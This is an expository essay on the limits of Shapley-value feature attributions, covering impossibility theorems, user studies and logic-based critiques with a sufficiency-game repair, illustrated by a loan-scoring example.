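The user sees n numbers instead of 2ⁿ − 1 Möbius coefficients. She can't see the part of the game that lies in the null space of the Shapley value, which is the space of games whose Shapley values are all zero. Béal and colleagues showed that this null space has dimension 2ⁿ − 1 − n. With 20 features, that is 1,048,555 of the 1,048,575 dimensions of the space of games.

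Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simple basis for this space in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, which they credit to Yokote and colleagues. For each group T of at least two features, let w_T be the game worth 1 when exactly one member of T is present, and 0 otherwise. In any joining order, the first member of T to arrive adds 1, the second subtracts 1, and every other feature contributes nothing. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so its contributions average to zero.

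Adding w₁₂ to the AND game gives the OR game, and adding ½w₁₂ gives the average of the two games. Adding −w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₃ − w₁₂₃ to the game of the linear model 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ gives the loan game.

A user can still safely infer that the attributions add up to the difference between the instance's score and the baseline's. Because a Shapley value is an average, the job's value of 3 also means that the job adds at least 3 points to some coalition and at most 3 to some coalition. The value doesn't identify either coalition, and a feature's marginal contributions may all differ from their average. For example, the missed payment has a Shapley value of −1, but its marginal contributions are all 0 or −3.

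If the instance and the baseline differ in only one feature, the explanation is exact. Suppose we compare the loan applicant with someone who also has a job and savings but no missed payment, and so scores 7. The missed payment then gets −3 and the other features get 0, which correctly explains why the applicant scores 4 and not 7.

Software could also report how much the Shapley values leave out. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) treats the Shapley values as a projection of the game and calculates the part the projection discards, to warn users against reading too much into an explanation. Even a crude version of this idea distinguishes the three models above. If we predict each coalition's value by adding its members' Shapley values, the prediction for a single feature is 1/2 too high for AND, 1/2 too low for OR and exact for the average.

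### Would more savings help?

An applicant may want to know how her score would change if she saved a little more. A Shapley value can mislead her about this even when the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2, and because the average output is 0, her Shapley value is also 2. Her output is already the highest possible, so increasing x would lower it, but she might infer the opposite from her positive Shapley value.

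Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution. This is efficiency.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

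For a model without interactions, the two properties determine each feature's attribution, which is the value of that feature's function at the instance minus the function's average. A method with both properties can treat interactions in any way that keeps the total right. Shapley values of the marginal game have both properties, and integrated gradients also have them under mild smoothness conditions. Every rule in the Weber set, including the bank's fixed-order walk, has them when applied to the marginal game, so the theorem applies whatever the joining order.

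Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model's output shows as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example rising or falling. She may use any rule, including a random one, that turns the attributions into a decision. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest such probability over all models with the second. Tossing a fair coin gives 1/2 for both. Always answering "falling" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

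The theorem states that specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1, which she could achieve without looking at the explanation. It requires two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the distance δ, and the baseline distribution gives some of these values a positive probability.
- The possible models include all those that have the behaviour in question within the distance δ and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with ReLU activations meet this condition if they are large enough.

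The theorem can be shown using models that depend only on savings. For these models, the attribution is the output at the applicant's level of savings minus the average output. Changing a model away from her level changes the average, and a suitable change can give the attribution any value while leaving the model the same near her level. So there is a model that rises near her level and another that falls there, both with an attribution of zero. Her rule has the same input for both, so it returns "falling" with the same probability q. It is correct with probability 1 − q for the rising model and q for the falling one, and these add up to 1. Specificity and sensitivity are the worst cases over many such models, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

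A Shapley value near zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, and the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But in the game w₁₂, both features have a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one from the full coalition changes the coalition's value from 0 to 1.

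### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof are artificial, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained each one's predictions for the same 20 test examples. The classifiers had average test accuracies between 80% and 100%.

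To measure how a network actually behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 altered copies of the example. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output varies more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They tried 40 cut-offs for each method and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

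The curves for Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Three methods that are more local (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but no method did on images. The results were similar when the neighbourhood was set to between 1% and 50% of the range instead of 10%. Bilodeau and colleagues published curves without summary scores, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

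The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results. For images, the software estimated Shapley values by blocking out groups of pixels, but the questions were about small changes to single pixels, so the explanations had little chance of answering them.

Suppose the models f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, are explained at x = 1. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for the slope in more than a quarter of cases. The proof also requires x to average zero, which the printed statement omits. Without this condition, a baseline distribution concentrated at 0.9 would be a counterexample for n = 2, because the signs would disagree for only about 1% of the models.

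### How much the theorem rules out

The main theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, since specificity and sensitivity are defined as worst cases. A rule that failed for one contrived pair of models would score no better than random guessing, even if it were right about every network that anyone has trained. How often users are wrong depends on which models occur in practice, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will be wrong half the time. The experiments are more informative about how often users will be wrong.

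The theorem also does not cover simple model classes. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can infer the direction of each feature's effect from its attribution and whether the feature is above or below its average. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how such background knowledge matters. The user starts with a class of models she considers possible. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, there is a positive probability that the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before.

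By this definition, Shapley values of the marginal game are informative about decision trees of small depth but uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, even with any finite number of explanations. Günther and colleagues conclude that a bank could make its explanations more useful by adding facts about the model, such as how stable its output is. In the opening example, for instance, an applicant who knows that the model has no interactions can infer from the values 1/2 and 1/2 that switching off either feature lowers the output by exactly half a point.

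A defender of Shapley values can also object that they were never meant to answer local questions, since they compare the instance with inputs that may be far away and are not defined as slopes. This is correct, and it means the fault lies with the users rather than the method. But researchers make this mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research that uses attributions to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes.

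A user can answer a local question by rerunning the model with changed inputs. The bank, for example, can rerun it with slightly higher savings and tell the applicant how the output changes. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model at random points near the instance, assuming a limit on how steeply its output can change. Suppose the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would find such a change, if it exists, with a probability of over 90%, and would never report one that doesn't exist. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a dozen would be enough for one feature.

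### Is linearity to blame?

Li and colleagues blame the linearity axiom for the size of the null space. They consider a user who wants to order features so that adding them one at a time raises the payoff as early as possible. They score an order by its inclusion AUC, the sum of the coalition values after each addition. In the loan game, the order job, savings, missed payment has the highest score, 2 + 7 + 4 = 13, and the Shapley values rank the features in the same order.

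Adding 10·w₁₂ to the game gives a coalition 10 more points if it contains exactly one of the job and savings. The Shapley values remain 3, 2 and −1, but the best order becomes job, missed payment, savings, with a score of 12 + 12 + 4 = 28. Ordering the features by Shapley value scores only 23.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for three or more features. One can divide the possible orders into at least two classes such that, for any game and any class, adding some game from the null space puts all the best orders into that class. With three features, each class consists of an order and its reverse, so an adversary can force any feature into the middle of the best order. The Shapley values still show which of two opposite orders is better, because the difference between the orders' scores is twice the difference between the Shapley values of the first and last features.

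There are also two four-player games for which ranking players by Shapley value gives the best possible order in each game but the worst possible order in their sum. If a bank had two models that behaved like these games, adding their explanations would give the correct Shapley values for the combined model, but those values would rank its features as badly as possible by this measure.

The alternative they propose fits a constant b and one number xᵢ per feature so that

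b + Σ xᵢ, summed over the members of S,

is as close as possible to v(S) over all coalitions. They measure closeness by adding up the absolute errors raised to the power p. With p = 2 the result is the Banzhaf value, which is linear. For any other p above 1, the rule is nonlinear once there are at least three features. A larger p puts more weight on the largest errors, and in the limit only the single largest error counts.

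The rule still satisfies symmetry and monotonicity, but not linearity or efficiency. It also satisfies a consistency axiom, under which a feature that always adds the same amount gets that amount and does not affect the other features' values. For the loan game, minimizing the largest error gives 3.67 for the job, 2.67 for savings and −0.67 for the missed payment. These values add up to 5.67, although the score is 4. Without linearity, the bank could no longer explain a forest one tree at a time. The applicant could no longer check that the values add up to the score, because the rule is not efficient.

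Li and colleagues compared rankings on 12 data sets, using small models of five boosted trees and 100 instances per model. On eight of the data sets, the nonlinear rule with p = 5 had a higher inclusion AUC than the best of 11 linear rules, which included the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The advantage ranged from 0.1% to over 30%. This is a real improvement for ranking features, since a single rule was compared with the best of 11.

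However, dropping linearity doesn't solve the underlying problem. The new rule also gives each feature 1/2 in AND, OR and the average, whatever p is. Any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must do the same, because in each game two interchangeable features share one point.

### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance, on both mathematical and human grounds. They objected to additivity and described a dilemma over how to treat absent features. The marginal game evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, which Slack and colleagues exploited by building models that discriminate against real people but appear unbiased on the inputs that Kernel SHAP uses. The conditional game avoids such inputs, but adding a redundant feature changes its attributions.

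Suppose a model is the AND of two independent features, A and B, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. At (1,1), each has a Shapley value of 3/8 in the conditional game. If we add an exact copy of B, called C, as a third player, A's value rises to 5/12 and B and C get 1/6 each, although the model's predictions for real people do not change. If B is a sensitive feature such as sex, an auditor who includes the copy could therefore report quite a different value for B from one who leaves it out. Auditors can avoid this by treating B and its copy as one player, which restores the value of 3/8, but with imperfect copies it is less clear which features to merge.

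The part of the argument about people uses three purposes of explanation from Selbst and Barocas: to respect the person affected, to help her get a different result, and to let others judge whether the model is acceptable.

Kumar and colleagues cite a review by Miller, who found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values often compare a prediction with the average output. When a bank scores applicants, that average may be a score that no applicant gets. The bank can make the comparison more relevant by choosing a different baseline, such as an approved applicant.

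Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer necessary causes. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People would name the temperature as the cause, since neither mutation is necessary. The Shapley values also rank the temperature first, at 2/3 against 1/6 for each mutation, although Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit among all three conflicts with people's preference for necessary causes.

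The objection about helping people get a different result is harder to answer. Suppose an applicant with no job, no savings and no missed payment scores 0, and the baseline is someone with both a job and savings who scores 7. Her Shapley values are −4 for the job and −3 for savings. She could easily conclude that finding a job would raise her score by 4 points, but it would raise it by only 2 unless she also saved. A better baseline doesn't help, because each Shapley value still averages the effects of several different changes.

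Kumar and colleagues note that there is no standard way to judge a model from Shapley values. Developers can use them to notice something odd, such as a large value for a feature that should be irrelevant, and then investigate. None of the theorems above is an argument against this modest use.

### Studies with people

Several studies suggest that people infer more from Shapley values than they should. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including SHAP. Many misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready for use. Passi and Jackson (2018) watched a corporate data science team present a model to managers, who judged it useful because some highly weighted features matched their intuitions.

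Such a match is weak evidence, since a good model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one sensor records the temperature plus an instrument error, and a second records only the error. An accurate model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor then gets a non-zero Shapley value, although its readings have no statistical association with the temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values among many methods that give importance to such variables. The attribution is correct about the model, but a user would be wrong to infer from it that the second sensor's readings are associated with the temperature.

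Better understanding doesn't always lead to better decisions either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people predicted the output of a clear model with few features more accurately but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested SHAP and found no evidence that it helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

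The most detailed evidence comes from the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets, covering pregnancy risk, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Participants decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". For comparison, they reviewed some cases without an explanation.

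The table shows odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no difference. To produce the explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The last column shows how often a network gave the same most important feature as a slower reference calculation.

| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
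| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 90% |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Marginal, drawn jointly | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Altered inputs with a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Inputs with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 90% |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the results don't rule out a moderate benefit. For separate marginal draws, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.7. Participants' accuracy depended much more on whether the model's score was right, and fell sharply when the score was far from the truth.

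In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the mean, conditional and altered-input versions of the explanations clearly raised confidence, but the increases for uniform and joint marginal draws were well within the margin of error. Their conclusion that explanations consistently raised confidence is therefore too strong. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The usual computer-based measures of explanation quality did not identify the versions that people found clear. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

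Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences to the definitions of the eight games, because they consider their networks accurate enough to rule out approximation errors. The last column of the table gives reason to doubt this, because the two versions that raised confidence most also had the networks that most often got the top feature wrong. Participants were therefore most confident when their chart was least likely to show the correct Shapley values.

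## Shapley values compared with logical explanations

A refused applicant might ask which facts about her were enough for the refusal. With a cut-off of 5, the loan model approves only applicants with a job, savings and no missed payment. Her missed payment was therefore enough, whether or not she had a job or savings. Yet in the game for the decision, the job and savings had Shapley values of 1/6 each, and the missed payment had −1/3.

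A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their values in the instance guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the refused applicant, the missed payment alone is the only minimal sufficient set, so her job and savings are irrelevant.

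Researchers in logic-based explainability call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. It works as a rule, which in this example is "if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse". An equivalent test for relevance is whether a feature belongs to some minimal set of features whose values someone could change to alter the prediction.

### A truth table worked in full

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values mislead people because they don't reflect this distinction. One of their examples is a switch, a model with three features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0. The output is therefore 1 for the inputs (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and 0 for the other four.

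They set v(S) to the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S, counting each input equally. The table shows this game for two instances.

| Features fixed | v(S) at (1,1,1) | Sufficient? | v(S) at (1,0,1) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| 1 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| 2 | 3/4 | no | 1/4 | no |
| 3 | 3/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| 1, 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
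| 1, 3 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| 2, 3 | 1 | yes | 1/2 | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |

At (1,1,1) the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so all three features are relevant. Feature 1 contributes 0 to the empty coalition, 1/4 to {2}, −1/4 to {3} and 0 to {2,3}. Its Shapley value is

(1/3)·0 + (1/6)·(1/4) + (1/6)·(−1/4) + (1/3)·0 = 0,

although it is relevant. Features 2 and 3 get 3/8 and 1/8.

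At (1,0,1) the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}. Feature 3 is irrelevant because the switch selects x₂, but adding it to either the empty coalition or {2} raises the value by 1/4. Its Shapley value is therefore (1/3)·(1/4) + (1/6)·(1/4) = 1/8. Features 1 and 2 have Shapley values of −1/4 and −3/8.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value. In the main example of *Explainability is NOT a Game*, a model with four features outputs 1 only when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees this output. But learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0.172, and each of the others gets −0.120.

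### How often the failures occur

*Explainability is NOT a Game* also counts cases across all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features, using all 16 inputs of each function as instances. "Outranks" means "has a larger absolute Shapley value than". The last column is the number of cases divided by the number of instances, which is an upper bound on the share of instances with at least one case, because one instance may contain several.

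| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Instances affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has the value zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature has zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.5% |
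| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The percentages of functions are high partly because every function has 16 chances to fail. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore tested decision trees trained on six small data sets with six to ten features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% of instances on one data set and in 25% to 59.4% on the other five. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero.

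Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with each kind of failure exist for any number of features above two or three, so the failures are not limited to small models.

### Must importance follow relevance?

The counterexamples count against Shapley values only if a measure of importance has to respect relevance. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states the premise that Shapley values, if they captured importance correctly, should be tightly connected to the features in minimal sufficient sets. Huang and Marques-Silva defend it by Occam's razor. If a sufficient set contains an irrelevant feature, the set is still sufficient without that feature, so no explanation has to include it.

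*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance may be two different and unrelated measures. It replies that features of paramount importance can have a Shapley value of zero, and that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had promised that the values would reflect any effect a feature has. This reply is more effective against that promise than against the objection, because it assumes that importance means relevance.

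In the switch example, changing x₁ alone at (1,1,1) leaves the output at 1, since x₂ and x₃ are equal. Feature 1 is relevant only because it can change the output together with feature 3, so a Shapley value of zero is not absurd. At (1,0,1), feature 3 is irrelevant once we know that x₁ = 1, but the model uses it for other inputs. An auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from its irrelevance here that the model never uses it.

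The refused applicant also has a reason to care about irrelevant features. Her job and savings did not affect the refusal, but they will get her approved once the missed payment drops off her record. If the bank told her they were irrelevant, she might stop saving.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a more convincing counterexample. Their model has two features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1, where α is any number except zero. At (1,1), feature 1 fixes the output by itself, and changing it always changes the output. The averages are

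- v(∅) = 1 − α
- v(1) = 1
- v(2) = 1 + α
- v(12) = 1

so feature 1 gets (α − α)/2 = 0 and feature 2 gets α. Whoever designs the model can give the irrelevant feature any non-zero value by changing outputs that occur only when x₁ = 0. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues exploits the same freedom to change a model far from the instance.

This model also addresses the criticism that the earlier examples were artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

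Another possible defence relies on the signs of the Shapley values. In the four-feature example, the positive value of feature 1 correctly indicates that x₁ = 0 made an output of 1 more likely, so a careful reader would not take it as a reason for the prediction of 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this defence because feature 1 plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. A better reason to doubt it is that, in 11.65% of the functions counted, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose value has the same sign.

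Some researchers defend SHAP by pointing to its record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote work by He and Shaposhnik that cites SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable when a paper used a SHAP value to claim that some feature determined a prediction, but the case for it is less clear when a paper used SHAP only to find features worth investigating by other means.

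### Blaming the game

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they and Létoffé instead argue that the failures come entirely from the value function and that the Shapley rule is sound.

The counterexamples support this. Feature 3 of the switch is not a null feature of the averaging game, so the axioms do not require its Shapley value to be zero. A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem. With the baseline (0,0,0), the Shapley values of the switch at (1,0,1) are −1/2 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2, which is relevant, and 1/2 for feature 3, which is irrelevant.

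Their mildest repair replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction for the instance and 0 otherwise, then averages as before. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 instances in total. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 instances, while the modified version never did. But if a model's output is already 0 or 1, this repair can at most reverse the signs, so feature 3 of the switch would get −1/8 instead of 1/8.

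### The sufficiency game

The full repair uses a different game:

w(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

Létoffé and colleagues' corrected SHAP scores are Shapley values. When features join a coalition one at a time, a feature's score is the fraction of possible orders in which it turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient ones.

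Suppose T is the only minimal sufficient set. Every sufficient coalition contains a minimal sufficient set, which must be T, and every coalition that contains T is sufficient. Then w(S) = 1 exactly when T ⊆ S, so w is the unanimity game u_T. Each feature in T has a Shapley value of 1/|T|, and every irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.

When there are several minimal sufficient sets, w is a sum of unanimity games. For the switch at (1,1,1), it is u₁₂ + u₂₃ − u₁₂₃, where the last term corrects for counting the full coalition twice. The Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 for feature 2 and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for each of features 1 and 3.

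| Example | Game | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at (1,1,1) | average | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| | sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Switch at (1,0,1) | average | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| | sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Refused applicant | baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| | sufficiency | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Suppose adding an irrelevant feature to S gives a sufficient set. That set contains a minimal sufficient set without the feature, so S was already sufficient. The feature is therefore null in w, and its score is zero. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set and contributes 1 when added to the other members of that set. Since no contribution in w is negative, its score is positive.

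Relabeling the outputs also leaves the scores unchanged, as long as different outputs remain different. In the model with α, feature 1 always gets 1 and feature 2 always gets 0. Likewise, switching from log-odds to probabilities does not change the scores if "the same prediction" means exactly the same number.

Exact equality is often too strict for a numerical score, so Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance. In the loan example, the choice of tolerance can change which features are relevant. With a tolerance of 0, all three features are needed to guarantee a score of 4, and each gets 1/3. With a tolerance of 2 points, the job and the missed payment are enough, and savings are irrelevant. With a tolerance of 3, either the job or savings alone is enough, and the missed payment is irrelevant.

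The sufficiency game also discards information that people may want. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show that savings counted in the applicant's favour. They always add up to 1, so they don't account for her 4 points. The sufficiency game of a sum of two models is generally not the sum of their games, so a bank can't explain a forest by scoring each tree separately and adding the scores.

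A few unusual inputs can determine the scores based on sufficient sets. For example, a model might have 20 features, each 0 or 1, and output x₁ except on the 19 inputs where x₁ = 1 and exactly one other feature is 0, for which it outputs 0. At the instance with all features equal to 1, changing any single feature changes the output, so only the full set is sufficient and every feature gets 1/20. The averaging game gives feature 1 about 0.45 out of a total of 0.5, which better describes a model that outputs x₁ on all but 19 of its 1,048,576 inputs. The equal scores better reflect what could change this prediction.

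### What the corrected scores cost to compute

Exact corrected scores are harder to compute than the usual ones for some models, such as deterministic decomposable circuits, a class of logical formulas that includes binary decision trees. For this class, the usual scores, which come from the averaging game, can be computed in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard. Huang and Marques-Silva had already explained why an efficient correction was unlikely. If a score were zero only for irrelevant features, we could use it to decide which features are relevant, and that problem is NP-complete for these circuits. The corrected scores can be computed in time polynomial in the size of a full truth table, but the table doubles in size with each added feature.

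Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with a tool called nuSHAP, which draws random joining orders and, in each one, credits the feature that makes the coalition sufficient. In their tests, they chose settings meant to keep a score's error within 0.0015 with at least 98.5% probability.

Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs would be too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP checks only a sample. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction. One check takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features.

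Marques-Silva and colleagues state that irrelevant features always get a score of zero. With a sample, this holds only for features that are irrelevant within the sample. Suppose the sample for the switch contains only (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), with outputs 0 and 1. For the instance (1,0,1), feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone both appear sufficient, so the scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, even though over all inputs feature 1 is relevant and feature 3 is not. Two inputs are a very small sample, but with 180 features, as in one of their data sets, any sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations computed from a sample are accurate about the data and may not fully reflect the model.

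They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They scored how well the rankings of the top five features agreed, from 0 to 1. The average score ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on iris, a data set with four features. Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" in these results, but that is too strong for iris and for mux6, where the average was about 0.7.

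Some of the disagreement may also come from estimation error in SHAP. In the 2023 tests by Huang and Marques-Silva, SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 3.53% of 3,200 instances.

In the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per explanation on the tabular data. On MNIST, it took 48.9 seconds, compared with 281.3 for SHAP. SHAP was faster on five of the eleven data sets. nuSHAP reused the samples that SHAP had recorded, so its figures probably exclude the time spent running the model.
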